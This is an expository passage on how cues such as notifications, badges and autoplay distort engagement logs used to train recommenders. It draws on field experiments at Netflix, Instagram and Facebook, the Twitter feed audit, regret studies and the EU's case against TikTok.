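It is unclear whether the disruption wears off. Fournier and colleagues also collected three weeks of records from the students' phones. The number of alerts students received and how often they checked their phones predicted the disruption better than total screen time did. The disruption was more than three times as large among students highest on both measures as among those lowest on both. This seems to conflict with Shelton's finding that students got used to the ringing. The difference may arise because a sound in a laboratory leads to nothing, while a real alert sometimes brings a message worth having, which would maintain the association.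 If so, a system that sends more alerts also makes its users more responsive to them, which speeds up the feedback loop. But the phone records show only a correlation, and people who are easily distracted may check more often and turn off fewer alerts.

### Badges that didn't distract

Many apps show a small red dot, or badge, on their icon when there is something new. Wiradhany, Pócs and Baumgartner (2024), in *Are Social Media Notifications Distracting?*, ran three experiments to test whether social media logos with badges interfere with visual memory. Participants saw one or four coloured shapes for a fifth of a second and, after a short gap, had to say whether a shape had changed colour. On some trials, logos appeared beside the shapes.

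In the first experiment, with 88 students, correct answers fell from 86 to 84 percent when the logos and badges were present. The second, with 206 students, mixed the trials at random so nobody could expect a logo, and neither the logos nor the badges made any difference. The third, with 68 students, added plain coloured squares as a comparison. Again the logos and badges had no detectable effect, and students did slightly worse with the squares than with the logos. In the second experiment, students who were preoccupied with social media did worse when a badge was present, but the third, much smaller experiment didn't reproduce this.

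These results contradict Fournier's less than they seem to. The badges were silent, still pictures that appeared together with the shapes, and they didn't stand for any message to the participant. A test of memory accuracy might also miss a short delay. But the results do count against the idea that the look of a notification is enough to take over people's attention. They are also a reason for caution about any single experiment in this field, including Fournier's, because the first badge experiment looked convincing until two more followed.

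However, people do seem to check apps more often when the apps display a badge, according to a study by Bartoli and Benedetto that Wiradhany and colleagues cite. If a badge can increase checking without measurably disrupting attention, some of that checking is probably a sensible response to learning that something is waiting.

### From attention to the tap

These experiments measured reaction times, memory, pupil responses and brain activity, and they show that alerts take attention. The software logs the tap that follows an alert, and the experiments don't show that this tap is involuntary.

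The participants kept working on the task while the alerts came in, which suggests, if anything, that people can put off responding to them. In an eye-tracking study by Koessmeier and Büttner, which Wiradhany and colleagues describe, people controlled their attention to a phone quite well during a task and were more likely to glance at it in the breaks. Laboratory tasks are short and participants are trying to do well, so these results may overstate how much control people have on an ordinary evening.

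The task that comes closest to testing involuntary action requires people to respond to some signals and hold back on others. Wegmann and colleagues used social media sounds as the signals to hold back. According to Wiradhany and colleagues, excessive social media users did worse, especially those who scored high on impulsivity. In a similar task, Gao and colleagues found that excessive users did no worse, though their brain recordings suggested they paid more attention to the notifications. So some heavy users may lose control over their response, but there is little sign of this in people generally.

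Most phone use doesn't begin with an alert, as Heitmayer and Lahlou's camera footage showed. *Emotion-related impulsivity moderates the cognitive interference effect of smartphone availability* distinguishes interruptions that come from outside, such as alerts, from those that start with the user's own boredom or wish for something more rewarding. In the footage, alerts prompted about 124 interactions in 200 hours, or roughly ten in a 16-hour day. Fournier's students received more than ten times that many alerts. The comparison is very rough because the two groups are different and one visit to the phone can deal with several alerts. Someone who picks up the phone 20 minutes after hearing a buzz may also appear on camera to have done so unprompted. Still, the comparison suggests that people leave most alerts alone, at least for a while. Field experiments that withhold alerts give a more direct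 estimate of how much phone use alerts cause.

Attention capture can distort a log even when every tap is voluntary. Suppose one in ten people who notice an alert decide to open it. If a louder sound raises the share who notice from 50 to 80 percent, taps rise from 5 to 8 per hundred alerts, and a system comparing the two would rate the louder alert's story as better. This is a form of exposure bias. The three extra taps are contamination only if the people who made them would, on reflection, rather not have looked, which cannot be determined by measuring attention.

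## Field experiments that switch off autoplay or withhold notifications

The direct way to measure how much behaviour a cue causes is to remove it for a random group of people and keep it for others. New releases, holidays and bad weather affect both groups equally on average, so the difference in their behaviour is the cue's incremental effect. Researchers at the University of Chicago did this with Netflix's autoplay, and Meta has done it with Instagram and Facebook notifications. Autoplay caused a good deal of viewing. Notifications also increased Facebook use at first, but within a year the people who got fewer of them were using it more. A cue with a large effect doesn't necessarily distort the feedback much, because people may be glad of what it led them to do.

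### Netflix without autoplay

When a Netflix episode reaches its credits, a button for the next one appears. With autoplay on, which is the default, the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer does something. With autoplay off, it starts only if the viewer presses the button. The setting therefore determines whether viewers have to act to stop watching or to keep watching.

Schaffner and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, recruited 76 US adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week. Half, chosen at random, turned autoplay off and the other half kept it on for 10 to 17 days in the summer of 2023. A browser extension checked the setting, which applies to every device on the account. Afterwards, the participants requested their data from Netflix and gave the researchers their viewing histories, which covered the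 experiment and the six months before it.

| Measure | Before the experiment | Effect of turning autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | about 50 minutes | 21.0 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 55.9 minutes | 17.6 minutes shorter |
| Gap between viewings within a session | about 1 minute | 24.4 seconds longer |
| Time between sessions | about 18 hours | no significant change |

Daily viewing rose in both groups during the experiment, but by 21 minutes less among the people without autoplay. The control group, whose settings didn't change, must therefore have watched over 21 minutes a day more than usual. Schaffner and colleagues suggest that people in a study about Netflix think about Netflix more, and so visit it more. That's plausible, and if it's right, taking part in the study changed viewing by more than turning off autoplay did.

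The result for session length is cleaner, because the control group's sessions stayed about as long as before. Without autoplay, sessions shrank by nearly a third. Some of this drop may be an artefact of the researchers' definition of a session as a run of viewings less than ten minutes apart. If someone leaves to cook for 15 minutes when an episode ends, autoplay starts the next episode while they are away, and the log shows one long session. Without autoplay, the same break splits the viewing into two short sessions. But splitting sessions can't by itself lower total daily viewing time, which also fell relative to the control group.

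The viewing log records what played, whether or not anyone was watching. Several participants said they fell asleep to Netflix or had it on in the background, and one put on *Pup Academy* for the dog, so some of the minutes that autoplay added probably didn't reflect a human reaction.

There was no sign that people who stopped earlier made up for it by coming back sooner, though a small change would be hard to detect in under three weeks. The statistics are also weaker than they look, because the researchers compared each group's average with 164 earlier periods of the same length that overlap almost completely. Six months contain only about 16 separate stretches of 11 days.

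Participants' answers give mixed evidence on whether the extra viewing was unwelcome. Before the experiment, 95 percent agreed that they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84 percent that they watched a reasonable amount. But 62 percent were reluctant to have content play automatically, even though every participant had autoplay on. Afterwards, about half of those who had gone without autoplay planned to turn it back on, about a third planned to leave it off, and 13 percent were undecided.

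Participants who wanted autoplay back mostly mentioned convenience. One didn't want to leave a comfortable bed to look for the remote. Another wrote, "I will end the episodes when I want to", even if that was halfway through one. A few were restoring what they were used to. One participant who liked autoplay off noticed for the first time how many episodes they were watching, because they now had to press the remote for each one. In the University of Chicago's *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix's autoplay*, Schaffner argues that the five-second countdown hardly gives viewers time to remember what they came for.

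Neither group's answer is quite considered approval. The participants hadn't seen the results, so those who planned to turn autoplay back on were weighing its convenience against drawbacks they didn't know. The researchers also excluded anyone who had ever turned autoplay off, which probably removed some of the people who disliked it most. Still, if half the users want a feature back after two weeks without it, it would be wrong to dismiss everything it adds to the log as contamination.

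Autoplay can also produce more viewing than the minutes it adds to the total. Suppose someone would have picked a 30-minute comedy without autoplay, but with it drifts through 40 minutes of a series instead. The cue produced all 40 minutes, but a comparison of totals shows an increase of only ten.

### From an automatic start to a training label

The Netflix histories also show how much the definition of a view matters. They list every video that played, including trailers and the clips that start automatically in the menus. This promotional material accounted for 46 percent of viewings but less than 2 percent of viewing time, since each clip ran for about 13 seconds. Counting each playback as a view would therefore greatly overstate how much promotional material these people watched.

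A minimum length would remove most of those clips, but not a 45-minute episode that started by itself, and a service that adds up minutes will count that episode in full. Counting only finished videos doesn't help much either, because a sleeping viewer will complete a dull episode that an awake one might abandon halfway through. A log can record that the episode started automatically, but this doesn't change the total unless the service uses that record to calculate it.

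The clips may also have influenced what participants chose to watch. Participants had already seen promotional material for 60 percent of the new series and films they started. This doesn't show that the clips persuaded them, because Netflix might promote titles that each person was likely to choose anyway.

To train a recommender, engineers turn each log entry into an example with a *label*, the number the model learns to predict. The inputs might be the user, the video and the time of day, and the label might be the minutes watched, or 1 if the user watched past some threshold and 0 if not. Training adjusts the model until its predictions are close to the labels. The service then runs the model on the videos it could show next and puts those with the highest predictions at the top.

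Suppose a service has two series with 40-minute episodes, and viewers who start an episode always finish it. (The numbers are invented.)

| Series | Go on to the next episode, autoplay off | Go on, autoplay on | Average minutes, autoplay off | Average minutes, autoplay on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drama | 60% | 65% | 24 | 26 |
| Dating show | 50% | 80% | 20 | 32 |

A model trained on the log with autoplay on would rank the dating show above the drama, reversing the order it would learn with autoplay off, and the service would start recommending the dating show to more people. Kleinberg and colleagues would take the dating show's larger jump as a hint that it is more moreish. Schaffner and colleagues looked into whether autoplay shifted viewing towards Netflix's Top 10 titles, but had too little data to test it.

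Their experiment doesn't show what Netflix's recommender does with the extra minutes, but Meta has described the corresponding step for alerts. In a 2025 engineering post, it explains that models decide which Instagram users get an alert, when, and about what, and that engineers train these models to optimise click rate and other measures such as time spent. A tap provoked by an alert therefore counts as a success when engineers train the model that chooses later alerts.

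### Instagram's move from clicks to incremental effect

Instagram sends some users a daily digest, an alert that lists stories they can view. Its engineers used to filter these alerts with a click model, which predicts how likely the user is to tap. The software dropped any alert with too low a predicted probability. This greatly increased the share of sent alerts that got a click. But many of the sent alerts went to people who were on Instagram a lot and would have seen the same stories anyway, according to another Meta engineering post.

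So the engineers tried to predict the difference that an alert would make. For user *i* they define

uᵢ = Prᵢ(active | do(send)) − Prᵢ(active | do(drop))

which is the user's chance of being active if Instagram sends the alert, minus the chance if it drops it. The "do" marks an action that the company takes, as opposed to a fact that it observes. This matters because the click model had been sending alerts mainly to active people. A simple comparison of people who got alerts with people who didn't would have credited the alerts with activity that was there already.

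No one can both get and not get the same alert, so Instagram can't observe u for any one person. But it can estimate the average u for similar people by randomizing who gets the alert. The engineers had the software drop each eligible alert with 50 percent probability. Suppose 10,000 of these alerts were for people who seldom open the app. About 5,000 are sent, and 1,750 of the recipients are active, compared with 1,000 of the 5,000 people whose alerts were dropped. The estimate of u for this kind of user is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15. Meta trained a neural network on the results of the real experiment to estimate u for each user.

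Instagram can send only a limited number of alerts, and it gets the most extra activity by sending those with the highest u. Ranking all the candidates first would be ideal, but they come up one at a time, so the software compares each one with a cut-off. A fixed cut-off let through too many alerts on some days and too few on others because the model's estimates drift. The engineers therefore convert each estimate into its rank among all estimates, a number Z between 0 and 1, and send the alert if Z ≥ 1 − r, where r is the share they want to send. With r = 0.3, an alert goes out if its estimate is higher than 70 percent of the others.

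Two invented users show how the methods differ. Ana opens Instagram on most days, and an alert raises her chance of being active from 0.90 to 0.92. Ben rarely opens it, and an alert raises his chance from 0.20 to 0.35. Ana taps 40 percent of her alerts and Ben 16 percent of his. Suppose Instagram has 1,000 users like Ana and 1,000 like Ben, but can send only 1,000 alerts.

| Who gets the alerts | Clicks | Active without alerts | Active with alerts | Extra active users |
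|---|---|---|---|---|
| People like Ana | 400 | 900 | 920 | 20 |
| People like Ben | 160 | 200 | 350 | 150 |

A click model picks Ana's group and gets 400 clicks but only 20 extra active users, because nearly all the clicks are from people who would have come anyway. An uplift model picks Ben's group and gets 150 extra active users.

Meta reports that it sent substantially fewer digests with the uplift model than with the click model, and that engagement did not decline. That was probably good for people like Ana, who stopped getting alerts about things they would have seen anyway. Meta lists a better user experience among the benefits, but the only evidence it gives is the lower volume.

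### Uplift still counts the unwelcome visit

An uplift model rightly subtracts the visits that would have happened anyway, but it still counts the unwelcome ones, as with the teasing alert. If Ben opens Instagram because his phone buzzed, scrolls for ten minutes and wishes he hadn't, the model counts that visit as a success, and a bigger one than any visit by Ana.

Suppose Ben's group would, on reflection, rather have done without 100 of their 150 extra visits, and Ana's group without 5 of their 20. If an unwelcome visit does as much harm as a welcome one does good, alerting Ana's group is worth 15 − 5 = 10, while alerting Ben's is worth 50 − 100 = −50. The click model selected the better group, but for a bad reason. Ben's group would be the right choice if they welcomed enough of their extra visits, perhaps because they forget about the app and are pleased to hear that a friend has posted.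 The uplift is 150 in either case, so a better uplift model would not help Instagram tell the two cases apart.

Subtracting the visits that would have happened anyway can even increase the contaminated share of what remains. Most of the 400 clicks from Ana's group come from people who like Instagram and would have opened it without the alert, so few of those clicks are likely to be unwelcome. The 150 extra visits from Ben's group come only from people who would otherwise have stayed away. The alert reminded some of them and provoked others, and a method designed to isolate visits caused by alerts will readily capture the provoked ones.

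Uplift takes some annoyance into account, since an alert may irritate a few people into staying away, which lowers its uplift. Ben's 0.15 might mean that the alert brings in 20 percent of users like him and puts off 5 percent. But uplift only captures irritation that soon makes people less active. Instagram randomised single alerts, so the people whose digest the software dropped tonight had on average received as many alerts over the past months as the people who got theirs. If months of alerts had made everyone less keen on the app, both groups would have been less active and the difference between them might not have changed. To detect such a slow effect, a company has to send the same people fewer alerts for a long time.

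### Facebook's year with fewer alerts

In one experiment, Facebook sent a group of users only a few notifications, and at first they used Facebook less. A company that relies on short experiments would have stopped there and gone back to sending more. Facebook's analysts suspected that users could be both satisfied and active, and kept the experiment going for a year. Their use gradually recovered, and by the end the group with fewer notifications was using Facebook more than before. The analysts, quoted in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023), attributed the gain to less disruption, which over time led people to visit more of their own accord. Doyle quotes the same team's summary and adds that most companies don't have the patience to wait that long.

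How misleading a short test can be depends on how fast people adjust. Suppose that cutting alerts lowers use by 2 percent at once and eventually raises it by 1 percent, and that after *t* months the difference is

D(t) = 1 − 3e^(−t/4)

percent. A two-week test would show a loss of about 1.7 percent. The loss would disappear after four and a half months, and a one-year test would show a gain of about 0.85 percent. These numbers are invented, but with anything like them the two-week result has the wrong sign, and adding more users to the test would only make the company surer of it.

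The recovery has several possible explanations. When alerts are rare, people may learn that the ones they get are worth opening, the reverse of the habituation that laboratory studies find with sounds that lead to nothing. Fewer people may switch alerts off. But some may have started checking Facebook more often because they could no longer rely on alerts to learn when something had happened. The log would record those checks as self-started use, though they could be just as thoughtless as tapping an alert. The analysts report that satisfaction rose along with use, which makes such checking less likely to be the main explanation.

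They also recommend sending only the notifications that users would be likely to rate five out of five in a survey. This goes further than sending fewer notifications, because it selects them by predicted survey answers instead of past behavior. It also makes it harder to tell how much of any gain comes from sending fewer notifications and how much from choosing better ones.

The test is encouraging because engagement and satisfaction ended up moving together, so even a company interested only in engagement would have had a reason to send fewer alerts. The two won't always move together. Use recovered because the alerts had been harmful enough to make people come back less often, and milder regret may never have that effect, even over a year.

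Twitter, like Facebook, has found short-term responses misleading. Yan, in *Push Notifications*, cites its finding that most recommendation engines over-optimise for immediate responses, which harms long-term satisfaction. Yan also points out that users who disable notifications permanently stop receiving useful ones. According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, Facebook predicts how likely each user is to turn off push notifications, using signals that include how many of that type the user has clicked and how long ago they were last active. Because clicks are then part of the evidence that someone is content with their alerts, the system may treat a person who taps often and regrets it as safe to send more to.

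### Alerts that people want to keep

The cases so far involve logs that overcount approval, but logs of news alerts may also undercount it. Someone who reads on the lock screen that a bridge is closed has learned what they needed and puts the phone away without tapping. A click model then counts the alert as a failure, as does an uplift model if "active" means opening the app. The plain news alert in the earlier example is therefore at a disadvantage to the teasing one.

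One way to find out whether people value alerts is to ask them after they have received some for a while. The Engaging News Project's *Mobile News Notifications* did this with people assigned to get alerts from CNN or BuzzFeed News. Among those aged 18 to 29, 17 percent said they were very likely to keep the alerts on their phone, compared with 27 percent of those aged 30 to 49 and 37 percent of those aged 50 and over. Only age made a consistent difference; education, type of phone and earlier use of notifications did not.

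These are minorities, but "very likely" is a strong answer, and the researchers had picked the alerts for them. Silencing every alert would take away something that over a third of the oldest group was keen to keep. It would also remove the information along with the interruption. Delivering the same alerts in two or three batches a day removes only the interruption, so it is a better way to test which of the two people object to.

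Because of this age difference, averages can also mislead. A service that tested its alerts mostly on people in their twenties would underestimate how much people over 50 welcome them, and testing mostly on older people would lead to the opposite error.

### When software writes and times the alert

Alerts used to come from templates, so a company could test a wording once and reuse it for years. Now Kuaishou has a language model write several versions of each alert, and Douyin's agentic system, described in 2026, sets when each user gets the next one. Instagram's engineers want to use language models to rephrase alerts in more varied and friendlier language, and to recognise when two alerts mean the same thing.

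For now, Instagram deals with repetition by a simpler method. The engagement models give each candidate alert *c* a score R(c), and a second step lowers the score if the alert resembles one that the user got recently:

Score(c) = R(c) × D(c), where D(c) = ∏ᵢ (1 − wᵢ pᵢ(c))

Here *i* indexes features such as the author and the type of content. pᵢ is 1 if the alert is too similar to a recent one in that respect and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the models score an alert about a close friend's story at 0.9 and an alert about a reel at 0.6. If the user has just had an alert about the same friend and another about a story, and the penalties are 0.3 and 0.2, the story's score falls to 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, below the reel's 0.6.

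Meta reports that the penalty significantly reduced the daily number of notifications and raised the click rate. Its engineers had worried that repetitive alerts feel like spam and lead people to turn them off, so the penalty probably makes the alerts less tiresome. It doesn't change what R has learned. An alert that scores high because it provokes taps keeps that score as long as it differs from the last few, and a language model that is good at finding new wordings would make the penalty easier to avoid.

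Software-written alerts also make experiments harder to interpret. If every user gets different text at a different time, there is no fixed cue to test, and an A/B test measures only the average effect of the whole system in its current state. A short test may also miss later effects. If Douyin's users adjust as slowly as Facebook's did, ByteDance's 14-day test would have captured their first response and missed most of what followed. The obvious remedy is to keep a random group of users on few alerts for a year, as Facebook did, while the software keeps changing for everyone else.

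### The European Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "addictive design" breaches the EU's Digital Services Act. The design includes infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission believes that TikTok puts users into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new content, and that TikTok failed to assess the harm this could do.

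The Commission also accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Engagement models learn from the same kinds of records. A visit at two in the morning raises TikTok's totals for opens and watch time, while the Commission treats it as a possible symptom of compulsive use. The log entry would be the same for a teenager who can't stop and a nurse relaxing after a late shift. The user's age and a pattern over many nights would make compulsive use more or less likely, but someone would still have to ask the users or run an experiment to find out.

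The Netflix experiment supports the Commission's case only in part. It shows that turning off autoplay can shorten sessions considerably. But TikTok users usually swipe to get the next video, which Schaffner and colleagues note could count as a form of active consent. Removing infinite scroll might therefore have a smaller effect than turning off Netflix's autoplay did, or a larger one, since a choice between 30-second videos comes up far more often. An experiment on TikTok users is needed to find out.

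The evidence bears more directly on the Commission's complaint about TikTok's existing safeguards. The Commission found that the screen-time tools add little friction because they are easy to dismiss. On Netflix, the slight friction of having to reach for the remote was enough to make a difference. The important difference between the two may be that a Netflix viewer with autoplay off stops watching by doing nothing, whereas a TikTok user who dismisses a reminder carries on. At this stage the Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

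A TikTok spokesperson called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The fine could be up to 6 percent of the worldwide turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

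In July the Commission issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram too, and it wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). On 6 November it objected that the more a TikTok user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, describes research by Amnesty International in which a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour.

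None of these findings is final. TikTok can reply, and if the Commission isn't satisfied, the Commission can issue a non-compliance decision and a fine (McNeil, 2026, *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*). In mid-November, TikTok had yet to respond formally to the latest findings, which it calls fundamentally inaccurate.

The European Commission published its proposal for a new law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would let users switch off addictive features. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

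An off switch may change very little. Netflix has had one for autoplay since 2020, but it's in the account settings on the website, and 92 percent of the participants in the Chicago experiment usually watched on a television. Most of them disliked autoplay, yet none had ever turned it off. Dittmer wants safer settings to apply by default, which would also make the feedback much more informative. When autoplay is on by default, viewers may leave it on because they like it or because they have never heard of the setting. If it were off by default, the half who wanted it could turn it on, and Netflix would know that those viewers had at least chosen it.

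## Surveys that compare what people did with what they wanted

Researchers can measure how much behaviour a cue caused by removing it, but they have to ask people whether they were glad they acted that way. Economists call the answers *stated preferences* and call preferences inferred from behaviour *revealed preferences*. In the studies so far, the two overlap but don't match closely, and the clearest gaps concern political posts and aimless scrolling. Survey answers are also imperfect, so a gap isn't necessarily evidence that the behaviour was unwanted.

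### Twitter's algorithm and its readers

The most thorough comparison is an audit of Twitter (now X) from February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ordered the main feed by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for two minutes. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US users and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's algorithmic feed and covered the screen so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed.

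Participants then saw the tweets from both sets shuffled together. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it, scored as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. They also rated the author's emotions and their own. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, which measure how much the averages for the time-ordered tweets typically vary between users.

| What participants reported | Algorithm's tweets compared with time order |
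|---|---|
| Wanting such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |

The algorithm did slightly better than time order overall but worse on politics, where the extra anger was also greatest. Readers may misjudge how angry an author is, but the pattern was similar when GPT-4 labelled the same tweets. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) separately found that Twitter amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

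The political gap is real but small. In the preprint of the same title, Milli and colleagues (2023) report average scores of 0.519 for political tweets in time order and 0.465 for those the algorithm chose. The difference is about the same as if one answer in twenty changed from "yes" to "indifferent". Readers wanted most of what either feed showed them.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that Twitter has kept some users on a time-ordered feed since 2016, and that they saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day than users on the algorithmic feed. The algorithmic feed is well ahead when judged by use but barely ahead when judged by what readers say.

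This doesn't prove that reflexive reactions misled the algorithm. Milli and colleagues didn't record whether participants would have clicked on these tweets, so wrong predictions could also explain the algorithm's poor choices. The time-ordered tweets also had an advantage, since they all came from accounts the reader had chosen to follow.

### Ranking by what readers said they wanted

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same roughly twenty tweets, keeping the ten with the highest stated preference and breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed, and more happiness.

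The drawback is that almost all of the reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the opponents were about as common as before. A feed built on stated preferences might therefore show people even more of what they already believe.

In the earlier audit of Facebook, by contrast, ranking by stated preference reduced the feed's bias towards people's own race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, people's considered approval can be as partisan as their clicks, and recovering it wouldn't by itself make a feed more civil.

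The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility. That greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more tweets from their own side. But the rule adds a judgement that the readers hadn't expressed, about what is good for public debate. There were also few tweets to choose from, and half of them had been picked for engagement, so nobody knows whether readers would have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if more had been available.

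### Which sessions people regret

Twitter users were judging tweets they hadn't yet reacted to. Other researchers ask people about sessions they have just finished and compare the answers with their phone logs.

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week. Whenever a participant closed one of 12 social apps, a questionnaire asked how much they regretted the session and whether they had spent less or more time than they intended. Over 1,445 sessions, regret averaged 3.46 on a scale from 1 to 7. Regret correlated at 0.48 with spending more time than intended, but at only 0.20 with the logged length of the session. Squared, these correlations account for 23 percent and 4 percent of the variation in regret, so a company can infer very little about regret from session length alone.

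The comparison favours intentions somewhat, because people reported the overrun and the regret in the same questionnaire, and someone annoyed with themselves may conclude that they stayed too long. It is also unclear whether most sessions overran. Participants rated 81.3 percent of them at 4 or above for time spent, but 4 is the midpoint of a scale from "much less" to "much more", and the average was 4.19.

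Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, avoided the first problem by asking about intentions in advance. In sampled sessions, their 17 participants saw the question "why are you here" when they opened an app. The software then took a screenshot every five seconds, and at eight in the evening participants reviewed their sessions and rated their regret. The researchers recorded 3,946 app sessions over the week. A language model sorted 34,313 screenshots from five social apps by activity and agreed with human coders about 79 percent of the time.

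People most regretted sessions they started with no specific goal, followed by those they started in order to browse social media. Among activities, they most regretted looking at recommended posts and comments, and least regretted messaging. One participant, who often opened Instagram out of habit, said, "I don't even know why."

When participants had opened a social app to communicate, only 37 percent of the screenshots showed them doing so. Their regret was only slightly higher in sessions where they strayed from that plan, averaging 3.02 compared with 2.87 where they didn't. It averaged 3.95 when they had planned to browse. Unintended use is therefore not necessarily unwelcome, and a service that discarded all of it as contaminated data would lose a lot that people didn't mind.

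Neither study shows that a cue caused the regret. Guo's participants said they often turned to their phones to put off something else, and they might have regretted whatever they found there.

### What platforms have learned by asking

Companies have known about this gap for years. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Cunningham and colleagues quote this in their account of a workshop where staff from seven large platforms and academics discussed signals other than engagement.

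Five of the seven platforms already used *item-level surveys*, which ask about one post, for example whether it was worth the user's time. The platform shows the question to a random sample of users and trains a model on their answers to predict what everyone else would have said. It then uses these predictions to rank posts, alongside predicted clicks and watch time.

Models that predict survey answers aren't very accurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a normal distribution, picking the video with the highest prediction out of 100 raises the expected answer by about 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 standard deviations, a fifth of what perfect prediction would achieve. The models also use engagement as an input. If long viewing usually goes with good ratings, a model may predict a good rating for an episode that only played because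 of autoplay, which reintroduces the distortion the surveys were meant to remove.

Another signal comes from controls such as "see less". Users' choices there correlate well with their survey answers, but only a few percent of users touch the controls. Answers to questions about overall satisfaction hardly change in experiments. Scores for the quality of a post look more promising, at least over long periods. When Facebook removed many of these scores, including its penalty for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. Similarly, when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was rising.

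Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, meaning that users kept coming back, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. Meta has since published some in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), which reports that a model trained on survey answers raised engagement, retention and satisfaction together. The survey asks a random sample of viewers "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Social Media Today reports that the match between recommendations and users' "true interests" rose from 48.3 percent to over 70 percent.

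But interest isn't quite the same as approval. Someone who loves football can truthfully rate their interest in a football clip five out of five, even while wishing they had gone to bed an hour ago.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally given more weight to what people choose than to what they say they want, for good reasons. A person who spends an evening on one series gives up whatever else they could have done with that time, while saying "I'd like more documentaries" requires no sacrifice and sounds good. Stated preferences can also predict later behavior poorly, and participants may give the answers they think the researcher wants.

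Companies also have far more data on behaviour than survey answers. Suppose someone watches 100 videos a day, sees one survey a week and answers one survey in five. The company then has 3,500 watch times for every answer. It can learn this person's tastes from their watch times, but it has to infer their stated preferences mostly from other people's answers. The people who answer also aren't typical. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which only a small share of users gave explicit feedback, and those users tended to be more expressive.

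Someone who says they dislike a service but uses it every day for years may be wrong about how much they value it. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly time-ordered feeds in 2020, those users spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram over three months. Anyone who thinks the ranked feed is worse for those users has to explain why they spent less time on the replacement.

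What people do is stronger evidence of what they want when it takes some decision or effort, such as coming back next month, following an account or writing a long comment. Letting the next video start takes none, and people notice the lost time only at the end of the evening. In the two-self model, the reflective self decides whether to follow an account but may never get to decide whether the next video plays. The platforms' experience fits this, since workshop participants found that longer, higher-effort and more intentional forms of engagement tended to be better for retention.

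The objection that people answer surveys to make themselves look good doesn't fit all the evidence either. If Twitter users had only been trying to look good, they would presumably have rejected posts attacking their opponents, but they did not.

### A survey is a cue too

A questionnaire is also a cue, because it prompts a response. In Ahmed's study, it arrived as a phone notification just after the participant closed the app. One person rated 245 sessions in about a week.

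Showing a questionnaire to people at random doesn't prevent bias if those who answer it differ from those who dismiss it. Suppose 1,000 people see a pop-up after a video that half of them regret watching. If 10 percent of the satisfied viewers answer, but only 4 percent of the regretful ones do because they are keen to leave, the company gets 50 good ratings and 20 bad ones and concludes that 71 percent liked the video.

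People can also answer surveys without thinking. Milli and colleagues paid $10 for a half-hour survey and included two tweets with an obvious political leaning to check that respondents were paying attention. About one in seven of the completed surveys (296 of 2,026) failed the check. People who answer a pop-up in a feed are unpaid, and their attention usually isn't checked. A hurried tap on the fourth star may be as reflexive as the click it was meant to correct. This is one reason some developers are interested in delayed ratings.

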